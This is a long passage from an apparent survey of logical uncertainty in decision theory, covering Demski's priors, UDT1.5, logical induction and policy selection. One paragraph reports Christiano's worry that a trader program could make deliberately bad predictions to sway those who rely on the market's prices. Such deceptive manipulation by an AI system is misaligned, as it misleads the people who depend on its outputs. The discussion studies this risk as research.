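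An agent could therefore get a prior that leaves the digit uncertain by stopping the approximation early. But the logical facts in the prior would then depend on when the approximation stops and on the order in which the program looks for contradictions. A faster search method would put more facts into the prior in the same time.

The process also generalises badly from examples. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each confirmed case makes the conjecture more probable, but its probability never approaches 1, because however many cases the process has accepted, it may still draw "there is a counterexample" without contradicting them.

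*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn's note from a December 2013 workshop, describes a more surprising failure that Paul Christiano had noticed. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated statements are true. Each should have a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process draws short statements first and flips a fair coin for each until it has used up the allowed number of false ones, which happens after about 2 × 10^99 statements. It must then accept all the rest. A short statement therefore gets a probability of about 0.5. This matters for logical coins because people usually bet on digits they can describe briefly.

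The problem remains after conditioning on the 90% figure, which eliminates every theory with a different share of true statements. Fair coins would almost never produce 90% by chance, so nearly all the remaining weight is on theories in which the process drew the 90% statement early and then flipped its coins.

Benja Fallenstein and Christiano devised a related process that starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms in a fixed order. If the next axiom is independent, meaning that the theory so far can neither prove nor refute it, the process chooses at random between adding the axiom and adding its negation. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms gets a positive probability. But once the theory includes the axioms of arithmetic, the process never chooses a digit of pi at random, because those axioms already determine it.

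Changing the odds of the coin flips would not help. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to recover any coherent set of probabilities by adding independent sentences one at a time with the appropriate odds. A prior that leaves the digit open must allow some inconsistent theories.

### Three attempts at a prior over inconsistent theories

Vladimir Slepnev brought this problem to a workshop in September 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. His *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes what he and Christiano tried. They wanted an agent that would pay Omega in a wager on a digit of pi but would still compute the digit if someone offered it a plain bet. Its prior might be a distribution over theories its creators did not know to be inconsistent.

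They began by relaxing the Fallenstein–Christiano process so that it rejects a theory only if there is a short proof of a contradiction. Slepnev calls a theory without such a proof locally consistent. The relaxed process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 100 lines, and the theory so far, T, leads to a contradiction in 80 lines with axiom A and in 70 lines with not-A. The process can then add neither A nor not-A. It would not have rejected T earlier, because proving a contradiction from T alone requires combining both proofs, which takes about 150 lines. One could go back and adjust the earlier probabilities, but Slepnev saw no way to guarantee that they would converge instead of oscillating forever.

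The next idea was to grade complete theories instead of building them up. Each theory gets a quality between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen test of local consistency. Consistent theories pass every test, so they have quality 1. A statement's quality is the quality of the best theory that contains it, and A "counterfactually implies" B if "A and B" has the same quality as A. For example, suppose the digit is even, and the best theory in which it is odd has quality 0.99. If the best theory in which the digit is odd and the agent pays also has quality 0.99, and the best in which the digit is odd and the agent refuses has quality 0.98, then an odd digit counterfactually implies that the agent pays, but not that it refuses.

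This definition gives contradictory answers wherever the assumption leaves a question open. Peano arithmetic plus the statement that it is consistent has quality 1, and so does Peano arithmetic plus the statement that it is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore counterfactually implies both statements.

Slepnev and Christiano then returned to proof length. When an agent does not take an action, there is usually a natural proof of what the action would have earned, which works through the payoffs. There are also spurious proofs, which first simulate the agent to show that it does not take the action, then assume that it does and derive any payoff from the contradiction. They tend to be longer because simulating the agent takes many steps.

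If each proof gets a weight that depends on its length, the weights have to be compared with one another to yield probabilities, because in a complicated problem every relevant proof is long and every weight is tiny. For example, if the weight halves with each extra line, proofs of 1,000 and 1,003 lines both have negligible weights, but the ratio of those weights is 8 to 1, which gives probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9.

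Slepnev obtains these ratios from a random process. Write A for the agent's action and U for the payoff. Generate random proofs in some theory, with shorter ones more likely, and discard the invalid ones. Then define

P(U = u | A = a) = Pr(the proof shows "if A = a, then U = u") / Pr(the proof shows "if A = a, then U = some value").

For each action, the probabilities of the different payoffs add up to 1. If the theory proves only true statements, the action the agent actually takes leads to its actual payoff with probability 1, because no valid proof links that action to a different payoff. For other actions, the short, natural proofs have the most influence on the probabilities.

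This definition does not require the theory to be consistent. One can apply it to Peano arithmetic plus "the millionth digit is odd" even if the digit is even, because the proofs that use the contradiction are long. One can also assign weights w₁, w₂, … to several such theories T₁, T₂, …, choose a theory according to those weights, and draw the random proof from it. An agent can estimate the result to any desired accuracy from a finite sample of proofs.

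### UDT1.5 in a wager and in a plain bet

An agent that used these probabilities to choose actions would still do badly on simple bets. Suppose the digit is even, and someone offers to pay the agent $10 if it is odd, provided the agent pays $5 if it is even. With equal weights on the two theories, accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $5 = $2.50, so the agent accepts and loses $5, although it could have computed the digit first.

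Slepnev solved this with a device from Wei Dai's proposed "UDT2". The agent chooses which program to run next instead of which action to take. He called the resulting algorithm UDT1.5, to avoid using up a whole version number on something that might be wrong. Let qᵢ(B, u) be the probability that a random valid proof in Tᵢ shows "if the agent runs program B, then U = u". Then

P(U = u | the agent runs B) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ(B, u) / Σᵢ Σᵥ wᵢ qᵢ(B, v),

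where v runs over all possible payoffs. The agent looks for the program with the highest expected payoff, runs it and returns the result.

In the plain bet, the agent can now consider a program that computes the digit and accepts only if it is odd. The agent can evaluate this program without computing the digit, because each theory has the digit's parity as an axiom. The table assumes that the two theories have equal weights and equally probable proofs.

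| Program for the plain bet | Theory with an even digit | Theory with an odd digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −$5 | +$10 | +$2.50 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compute the digit, accept only if odd | $0 | +$10 | +$5 |

The agent picks the last program, runs it, finds that the digit is even, and declines the bet. If computing the digit cost $3 and the payoff included that cost, the last program would be worth only $2, and the agent would accept the bet without computing anything. UDT1.5 can therefore make the comparison that Savage wanted for his bettor, though it ignores the computation needed to find the best program.

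In counterlogical mugging, suppose Omega judges the agent by the shorter-proof rule. If the digit is odd, Omega looks for the shortest proof of what the agent's program would do on an even digit.

| Program for the mugging | Theory with an even digit | Theory with an odd digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |
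| Compute the digit, pay only if odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent gains nothing by computing the digit here, because Omega can quickly prove that the program that computes it would refuse to pay if the digit were even. The agent runs the program that pays, even if it has ample time to compute the digit, and loses $100 in the only consistent world.

This result depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose Omega tells the agent's program that the digit is even and watches what it does. A program that ignores the message, computes the digit and pays only if the digit is odd would then earn $10,000 in the theory where it is odd and lose nothing in the theory where it is even. Its expected value is $5,000, which is $50 more than that of always paying. UDT1.5 would therefore choose this program, find that the digit is even, and refuse to pay.

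### Who chooses the theories

Slepnev claims only that UDT1.5 solves the problem "given a suitable prior", and he doesn't say where the theories and their weights come from. A programmer who gives the two parities equal weights may still not get even odds, because the definition pools the proofs from all the theories, and a theory in which the payoff takes longer to prove has less influence. Suppose a proof loses half its weight with each extra symbol, one proof dominates in each theory, and the proof for an odd digit is seven symbols longer. The probability of an odd digit is then 1/129 instead of 1/2, and paying Omega is worth about −$22 instead of $4,950. The proof for an odd digit may well be longer, since it has to establish what Omega would predict. Calculating the probabilities within each theory before averaging them would remove this effect, but the definition in the workshop notes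 doesn't do this.

Stored theorems also cause problems here. If the agent adds "the millionth digit is even" to every theory's axioms so it can use the fact freely, a contradiction follows in one step in the theory where that digit is odd. Short proofs in that theory then link every program to every payoff, so the agent can no longer use it to distinguish paying from refusing. A theory that includes 1 + 1 = 3 has this problem even without stored theorems. The designer therefore has to keep some stored theorems out of the agent's prior, and has a practical reason to exclude theories that contradict very simple facts.

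One participant in the 2012 discussion had already objected to weighting theories, arguing that an agent should care about the structures that statements describe, such as possible worlds, and not about the statements themselves. An inconsistent theory describes no structure, so it is unclear what an agent values when it gives that theory a weight. Slepnev left open whether an agent should have separate weights for worlds and theories, or whether a single kind of uncertainty could cover both.

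Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) proposes a different prior and is more explicit about what the prior contains. Christiano had published an algorithm in 2014 that relaxes logical consistency to suit reasoners with limited resources, as MIRI's *New report* (2014) explains. He had also noticed a paradox in which an agent could respond differently to a proof from its own theorem prover and to the same proof from another computer it knew to be equally reliable. Demski wanted a prior for which the source of a proof makes no difference.

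He again draws sentences at random, but tests them only against propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") and a logic of provability. The latter covers general facts about what Peano arithmetic can prove, including the principle that whatever it proves is true. A computer can always complete these tests, so the prior is computable. The prior leaves open whether the millionth digit is even. If the agent learns, from any source, that Peano arithmetic proves the digit is even, it becomes certain of this.

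But the tests don't depend on anything else about a sentence, including its arithmetic, so Demski's prior also leaves 1 + 1 = 2 uncertain until the agent learns that the statement has a proof. He expected this to make little difference in worlds that don't interact with other possible worlds, but Omega's wagers involve such interaction. If Omega based its offer on whether 1 + 1 = 2 and made the reward large enough, an updateless agent with this prior would pay.

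## 2016: logical induction

Mathematicians often become more confident in a statement before anyone has proved it. After Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, many people found the twin prime conjecture more credible, although it requires a distance of exactly 2 and does not follow from his result. The priors of 2012 and 2013 respond to proofs and contradictions but generalise badly from evidence of this kind. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does better. It prices mathematical sentences like shares, and for many sentences the prices become accurate long before there is a proof.

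### A market in sentences

The algorithm receives theorems from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws one. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The published sentences serve as the agent's stored theorems.

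Each day the algorithm also gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. Prices can change from day to day as the list grows and the algorithm computes more.

Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that receives the day number n and writes an order in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order may depend on prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents and sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. This costs it $2.47. Its holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so it makes a profit either way.

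A trader can also profit without knowing anything about a sentence's subject matter. If a sentence and its double negation have different prices, the trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one.

### The logical induction criterion

Calculating a trader's gains or losses requires a value for shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate that value in every plausible world. A plausible world marks each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Until the deductive process settles the parity of a digit of pi, the digit is even in some plausible worlds and odd in others, much as Garber's physicist could leave an entailment open.

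A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. An algorithm that produces the prices of such a market is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when its nine shares might still be worthless. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. After that it gains 50 cents a day without limit, so these prices fail the criterion.

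A trader can exploit prices even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The criterion weakens the Dutch book condition, which rules out any certain loss. A logical inductor may lose money to a bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi, as long as no efficient strategy with limited losses can win without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their approach close in spirit to Hacking's, though their criterion limits what the bookmaker can compute rather than what the person must know.

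### How the algorithm sets prices

The prices and the traders' orders depend on each other. To deal with this circularity, Garrabrant and colleagues require orders to change continuously with prices. Suppose one trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares of a sentence at a price of p dollars, where a negative number means selling. It buys one share at 50 cents, sells one at 70 cents, and does nothing at 60 cents. If it were the only trader, the algorithm would set the price at 60 cents.

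If a second trader orders 5 × (0.3 − p) shares, the two orders add up to 7.5 − 15p, which is zero at a price of 50 cents. At that price, the first trader buys one share and the second sells one.

With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the prices of others. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider a rule that adjusts all prices at once:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + number of shares ordered)).

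Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the combined order for each sentence is zero, buys at $1, or sells at $0, so it cannot make a profit in any world. The algorithm searches for rational prices close to these and stops when the combined order on day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars. The total gain over all days is less than $1.

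If a trader's order did not have to vary continuously with the price, there might be no suitable price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price in between.

The algorithm must also deal with infinitely many traders. It lists all of them and admits one more each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. It then adds up all the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most that all the copies can lose together is

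Σ 2^(−k−b) × b = $2,

where the sum runs over all k and b.

If the copy of trader k with budget b gains G dollars in some plausible world, the combined trader gains at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2 dollars in that world. But the prices keep the combined trader's total gain below $1, so G is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). Every trader with limited losses therefore has limited gains, as the criterion requires.

### A trader that bets on even digits

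Let Eₙ be the sentence "the digit of pi in position 10^n is even". The positions have to grow quickly because a trader on day n has enough time to compute the nth digit. No known method can compute the digit in position 10^n in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions that grow even faster.

Suppose half of these digits are even in the long run, but the price of Eₙ on day n stays at 40 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait until the deductive process settles that digit, and then do the same with the current day's sentence. Half its shares eventually pay $1, so it gains 10 cents per share on average, or about $100 after 1,000 settled shares. An early run of odd digits could cost it a few dollars, but it never has more than one unsettled share at risk, and its average profit eventually outweighs the loss.

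For the trader to keep buying at 40 cents, other traders have to keep selling. These sellers lose 10 cents a share on average, and the algorithm scales down their orders as their budgets run out. The budgets of all the traders total only $2, so the sellers cannot fund unlimited gains, and the price at which the orders balance has to rise towards 50 cents. If the price were stuck at 60 cents instead, a trader that sold Eₙ would push it down in the same way.

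### Which prices become accurate

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two requirements, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it. They proved that logical inductors also meet ten other conditions that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed for reasoning under logical uncertainty. Three of their theorems most directly concern facts an agent has not yet deduced.

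The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader that never held more than one share could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limit is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence that they leave undecided. The limiting prices are therefore coherent, and an agent that used them as its prior would know every digit of pi. Demski's 2012 approximation also converges to coherent probabilities, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but it has no comparable guarantee about the probabilities before they converge.

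Logical inductors can also price theorems correctly ahead of their proofs. Suppose an efficient program can list theorems, one for each day. Then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take much longer to appear. For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this for all inputs. Running the program on any one input gives a proof for that input. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives a high price to "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" by day n, even if the run will take 2^n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

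This theorem does not let the algorithm predict the digits of pi. For each n, either "the digit in position 10^n is even" or "the digit in position 10^n is odd" is true, and the true statements form a sequence of theorems. But no known program can generate that sequence efficiently, because doing so requires knowing the digits.

The algorithm can still learn how the possible answers are related. Suppose an efficient program can list groups of sentences, all the same size, and exactly one sentence in each group is provable. Then the total price of the sentences in the nth group on day n approaches $1 as n grows. In the long run, this rules out a total price of $5 for tickets on all ten possible values of a digit.

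The theorem about frequencies covers the even digits in the trader example. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient rule can select infinitely many of them with a different long-run share of truths, even if the rule uses the market's prices. If an efficient program can list such a sequence and the deductive process eventually settles each sentence in it, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi in these positions are pseudorandom in this sense, but if they are, the price of "even" approaches 1/2 and the price of each of the ten values approaches 1/10. The price of any one sentence eventually moves to 0 or 1, when the algorithm reaches its proof or disproof.

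The share of true sentences does not always converge. Suppose the first sentence depends on the parity of one remote digit, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A price of 50 cents for each is sensible, but after a large group turns out true, most of the sentences so far are true, and after an even larger group turns out false, most are false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger theorem that also gives 50 cents in this case. It uses only selection rules that wait for earlier answers before selecting many more sentences.

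In the comments on Yuan's post about the paper, readers asked whether such an algorithm could use analogies between different fields, as mathematicians do. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that if an efficient program could reproduce a mathematician's hunches, a trader could bet on them, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the hunches. He had said in an earlier reply that an analogy would need to take the form of two efficiently listed sequences with matching entries. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies could take this form.

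### No promise about a given day

These theorems describe long-run behavior. For any margin of error, the nth price stays within it after some day, but the theorems do not specify which day. The trader that bets on even digits shows how slow the process can be. Suppose the deductive process settles the digit in position 10^n on day 10^n. The trader buys its first share on day 1, its second on day 10, its third on day 10^10 and its fourth on day 10^(10^10). Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their example traders for easy proofs and that cleverer ones would profit sooner. But the bound on gains is also loose. The formula above allows trader number 20, with a budget of $1, to gain up to about $6.3 million.

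No program can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a deadline after which a logical inductor's price for the theorem stays within that margin of $1. If a program could, one could take any sentence and run two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price is more than that margin below $1. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds, and if it is not, its price converges to something below $1, so the second succeeds. The searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

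The criterion also permits arbitrary prices on any finite number of days, so even "1 + 1 = 2" has no guaranteed price on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one can set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day.

The algorithm is also impractical to run. To find its prices, it tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it checks every way of marking the traded sentences true or false, which is more than a billion ways for only 30 sentences. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), calls the algorithm computable but inefficient, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is not meant for practical use. They compare it to the Solomonoff distribution, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run but that has helped people think about practical methods.

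The algorithm also cannot concentrate on a question that matters for a decision, because it does not choose what to compute next. Savage's bettor wanted to know whether computing a particular digit was worth the cost. Levine's survey of September 2026 restates the criterion in its original long-run form and suggests that an agent could use a logical inductor's prices to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before finding a proof. The prices could be a useful model for such estimates, but the theorems would not guarantee a good estimate for that one program by the time the agent has to act.

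### Which day's prices to decide from

The right confidence in a logical fact depends on how long one has thought about it. In slides for a talk on the paper, Garrabrant and colleagues contrast a ten-sided die with the tenth digit of the square root of 10. The probability that the die shows 7 is 10% however long one thinks, but the probability that the digit is 7 might be 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0% in the limit.

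An agent that faces Omega must choose which of these probabilities to base its decision on. Suppose Omega bases the counterlogical mugging on a remote digit that is in fact even. The table shows the value of paying at three stages of the algorithm.

| Stage | Price of "odd" | Price of "even" | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trader has yet placed an order for either sentence | 0 | 0 | $0 |
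| Traders know that one is true but cannot predict which | 0.5 | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| Prices reflect the proof that the digit is even | 0 | 1 | −$100 |

The prices in the first row are zero only because the algorithm assigns zero to any sentence no trader has ordered. Paying looks worthwhile only in the middle row. All three rows can belong to the same logical inductor, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one. A designer who picked the middle row because it makes the agent pay would be assuming the answer to the question.

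Choosing a day at least replaces a separate choice for each logical fact. Easy facts such as 1 + 1 = 2 will usually enter the prices before the parity of a remote digit of pi does, so one day's prices can include the first and leave the second open. But as with Demski's approximation, the result depends on the order of deduction, and a process that published digits of pi first would give its agent a very different prior on the same day. The prices can also reflect facts that are not yet on the list of theorems, because traders can compute them.

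An early day's prices may also be too incoherent for an agent to compare policies. To estimate the payoff if it pays, the agent would divide the price of "the agent pays and gets $10,000" by the price of "the agent pays". Garrabrant and colleagues warn that on day 17 the first price might be 12 cents and the second 1 cent, which would give a probability of 1,200%. They cap the ratio at 100%, but a capped ratio is still no basis for a decision. Waiting would improve the prices, but the agent might also learn the digit in the meantime.

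If the agent waits until the prices reflect that the digit is even, the price of "odd" approaches zero, so the agent cannot use the prices to work out what would have happened if the digit had been odd. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well their algorithm answers such questions. *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant co-wrote three years later, still lists combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

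## 2017 to 2019: deciding from an earlier state of knowledge

To decide whether to pay Omega, an agent needs probabilities that are sound enough for comparing policies but still leave the digit uncertain. A logical inductor, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is not guaranteed to produce such probabilities on any given day. By March 2017, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the algorithm's designers, had asked in *Open problem* for a separate prior that would permanently meet both conditions. He called it a thin logical prior, a name he credited to his colleague Jessica Taylor.

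### How a theorem can change an agent's goals

An agent that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 will accept a bet that loses $100 if the digit is even and wins more than $100 if it is odd. After deriving that the digit is even, it will refuse to risk any money on odd, however large the prize. Benson-Tilsen calls the weights an agent gives to different worlds its "caring measure". On this view, the derivation has changed the agent's goals. Its earlier self has a reason to prevent this, much as a saver may lock money away from a future self with more expensive tastes.

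One could object that the agent always wanted money in the real world and has only found out which world is real. Benson-Tilsen doubts that beliefs and goals can be separated this way. An agent's choices reflect only the product of a world's probability and the value at stake in it, so a 50% chance of something worth 10,000 and a 25% chance of something worth 20,000 lead to the same decisions. His reply works better for coins than for digits, because the world with the wrong digit is impossible, and someone who cares only about possible worlds never cared about it. But before the calculation the agent can't tell which world that is, so it has to give weight to both to act.

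An agent that is uncertain about a coin flip avoids the conflict by using a fixed prior to choose its policy. Benson-Tilsen lists four requirements for a prior that would let an agent do the same when it is uncertain about the result of a computation.

1. Thinking longer must not put new logical facts into the prior. A prior takes in a fact when it begins to penalise worlds that violate it. Benson-Tilsen would settle for a prior that is "updateless enough", perhaps judged by whether the agent still wants to rewrite itself.
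2. The prior must include, in some sense, what different policies lead to.
3. The agent must be able to use the prior to learn from computations of any length, because the world is too complicated to manage otherwise.
4. The prior must be thin rather than small. A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which computations to run next. An agent that starts from one is stable in a trivial way, but all one can say about its behavior is that it does what looked best at a single moment. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior that its designers understood well and that supported learning from later computations.

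An agent can learn without changing its prior. In the example of the urn of red and white balls, the agent keeps the same prior over the order of the balls and conditions on each draw in a separate step. It can skip that step to recover the original probabilities. Similarly, a thin prior would assign 1/2 to "the digit is even" no matter how precisely the agent computed the prior, and the agent would condition on the digit separately.

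Benson-Tilsen allows the prior to contain some logical facts. An agent whose prior includes 1 + 1 = 2 will refuse to pay Omega in a wager on that fact, but he sees no harm in this because the instability comes only from facts the agent learns later. His requirements therefore don't determine which facts to include. A prior containing a million digits of pi could meet them as well as one containing ten, provided no more were added later.

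Benson-Tilsen would like a logical counterpart to the maximum entropy prior, which adds no information beyond what a person already has. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces would give each face a probability of 1/6. But he suspects that what would have followed if a computation had given a different result is partly a matter of human judgment, in which case mathematics alone may not supply the prior.

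### Why an inductor cannot forget a digit

Benson-Tilsen uses a variant called a universal inductor, which receives no theorems. It can be applied to arithmetic by conditioning its prices on the axioms. Suppose we condition on enough of Peano arithmetic to define pi, and consider the binary digit of pi in place 10^100. On day 10, the price of "this digit is 0" is at best about 50 cents, because no trader has had time to compute the digit. By day 10^100, the price is close to $0 or $1.

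Between the two days, the traders computed the digit and changed their orders, but the axioms stayed the same. The agent therefore has no new statement it could remove to recover its earlier beliefs. It also cannot recover them by conditioning on the wrong digit, whose price is now close to zero. Charles Chihara raised a similar objection to Howson's treatment of old evidence, arguing that deleting a fact achieves little if everything else a person knows still implies it.

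Scott Garrabrant had tried to use a universal inductor as the prior of an updateless agent. In *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, he explains that such an inductor can be uncertain about which theory is true without being uncertain about what a computation returns. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then diverges generally needs a longer one. An inductor gives more probability to the simpler sequence, so a powerful one predicts digits far into the expansion correctly even without the information that it is dealing with Peano arithmetic.

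Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes what an agent can lose this way. An agent knows whether a secret bit is 0 or 1 and can take either $5 or $10. When the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward ($100 in the table), but only if a predictor who doesn't know the bit expects the agent to take the $5 when the bit is 0.

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
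|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take $5 if the bit is 0, and $10 if it is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that decides by its current prices always takes the $10. When the bit is 0, it cannot get the reward, and when the bit is 1, it cannot control what it would have done otherwise. Garrabrant compares the better policy to poker, and to the habit of refusing to answer certain questions even when one has nothing to hide, so that refusing reveals nothing when one does. An ordinary Bayesian agent could return to its prior and choose the better policy from there, but an inductor has no such prior.

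Paul Christiano agreed that traders' hidden learning was an important problem, but thought it was more natural to study it as a problem about belief, without wagers. A trader can be any efficient program, including one that reasons about how to achieve its own goals and makes bad predictions to influence whoever relies on the prices. People might therefore have reason to distrust an inductor even after it has run long enough to learn every logical fact they know. Christiano expected the problem to have a solution if the prior only had to avoid being actively bad, rather than be the correct one.

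Benson-Tilsen replied that the version about belief was probably more widely useful. He still found the decision problem compelling because he thought of an agent's goals as fixed, but learning logical facts seems to change them. The agent has to learn those facts. He wondered whether maximising expected value was the wrong ideal. Solving Christiano's problem would not settle what to do about Omega, since an inductor would still learn the digit even if all its traders predicted as well as they could.

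### A weaker reasoner in charge of a stronger one

Updateless decision theory handles coin flips easily because the agent that chooses the policy is as capable as the one that carries it out. It can work out in advance what to do on heads and on tails, and its later self only has to look up the answer. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (October 2017), Garrabrant argues that the two are not equally capable under logical uncertainty, because the later agent has done more mathematics. The earlier agent cannot write out a response to every possible result of every computation, so it has to choose a complicated program and leave that program in control.

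Garrabrant therefore treats logical updatelessness as a case of "robust delegation", in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one that it does not fully understand. He mainly has in mind people directing AI systems. He argues that an agent can be reflectively stable only if a single centre of control governs it throughout. The early agent must be able to run that centre, and the later, much stronger agent must still act on the centre's behalf.

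In Slepnev's example, the programmer who writes P could avoid this difficulty because a single instruction, "pay when asked", was enough. Most tasks need more detailed instructions. Suppose the programmer wants P to use new theorems to build bridges but to ignore them when Omega asks for money. The programmer has to describe that difference before seeing the theorems, and P may later meet cases that fit neither description. Choosing P also means judging a reasoner that knows things the programmer does not. The programmer's judgment is weakest there, so even someone who trusts the programmer's other decisions may have reason to doubt the choice of P.

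### Letting early prices choose a policy

An agent that can't recover its old beliefs from its new ones can still keep a copy of the old ones. This is the basis of policy selection, which Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, presented as a workable substitute for a thin prior. At stage n, the agent takes the inductor's prices from an earlier stage f(n) and uses them to choose a policy. The policy is a program that receives the prices of stage n and returns an action. With m = f(n), the chosen policy is the p that maximises

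E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ],

where U(x) is the payoff in the agent's problem number x, and E_m is the expected value by the prices of stage m. The formula uses an unknown x in place of n because n may be too large for the early traders to have priced any sentence about it. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, for example, all the problems from number 1,048,576 to number 2,097,151 have the same early stage, 20, and the agent treats them as one group. The policy itself can look up the true n and respond to it. The agent also picks a policy at random now and then, so that the market has evidence about policies it would otherwise never see in use.

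Demski expects the useful policies to be short and to rely on the later prices for most of the reasoning. In a plain bet on a digit of pi, a good policy is to take whichever side the prices of stage n favor. In the counterlogical mugging, a good policy is to pay when asked, whatever those prices are. The agent can thus use its later knowledge of the digit to win the plain bet and still ignore that knowledge when dealing with Omega.

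Suppose n is 1,000,000 and the digit is even. Suppose also that the inductor's prices reflect the rules of the wager by stage 50 and the digit by stage 500. The value of paying then depends on f.

| f(n) | Early stage | Early price of "odd" | Estimated value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n, rounded down | 19 | Unreliable | Unreliable | Could be anything |
| Cube root of n | 100 | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
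| Square root of n | 1,000 | Close to 0 | About −$100 | Refuse |

The agent that acts at stage 1,000,000 knows the digit in every row. The rows differ in whether the early stage comes before or after stage 500, so the designer's choice of f determines which logical facts count as part of the prior.

Agent Simulates Predictor works in much the same way. Suppose the agent can run the inductor to stage 1,000,000 and the predictor can run it only to stage 10,000. If the agent chooses its policy at stage 100, it does not yet know the prediction, but its prices can reflect that the predictor will repeat the stage-100 calculation and find the agent's policy. The agent adopts the policy of taking only the first box, and the predictor fills that box. By stage 1,000,000 the agent can see that the box is full, but it still leaves the $1,000 behind. If it had chosen at stage 100,000 instead, it would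 already have known the prediction and taken both boxes. A predictor that sees it do so repeatedly learns to leave the first box empty.

The agent can also exploit the predictor's exact rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to take both boxes just under 5% of the time, which earns about $50 extra on average. But if the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point of doubt costs the agent $10,000, while taking both boxes 1% of the time earns only $10, so the agent should always take only that box.

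In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do so than never exist. To select the policy of planting flowers, the early stage has to be early enough that the agent's own existence is still uncertain. That is possible if the agent's existence is a logical fact that takes time to derive. But if the designer has added axioms about the agent, or the agent's sensory data, to the list of theorems, even the first prices may reflect that the agent exists, and policy selection no longer solves the problem so easily.

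### Where to set the early stage

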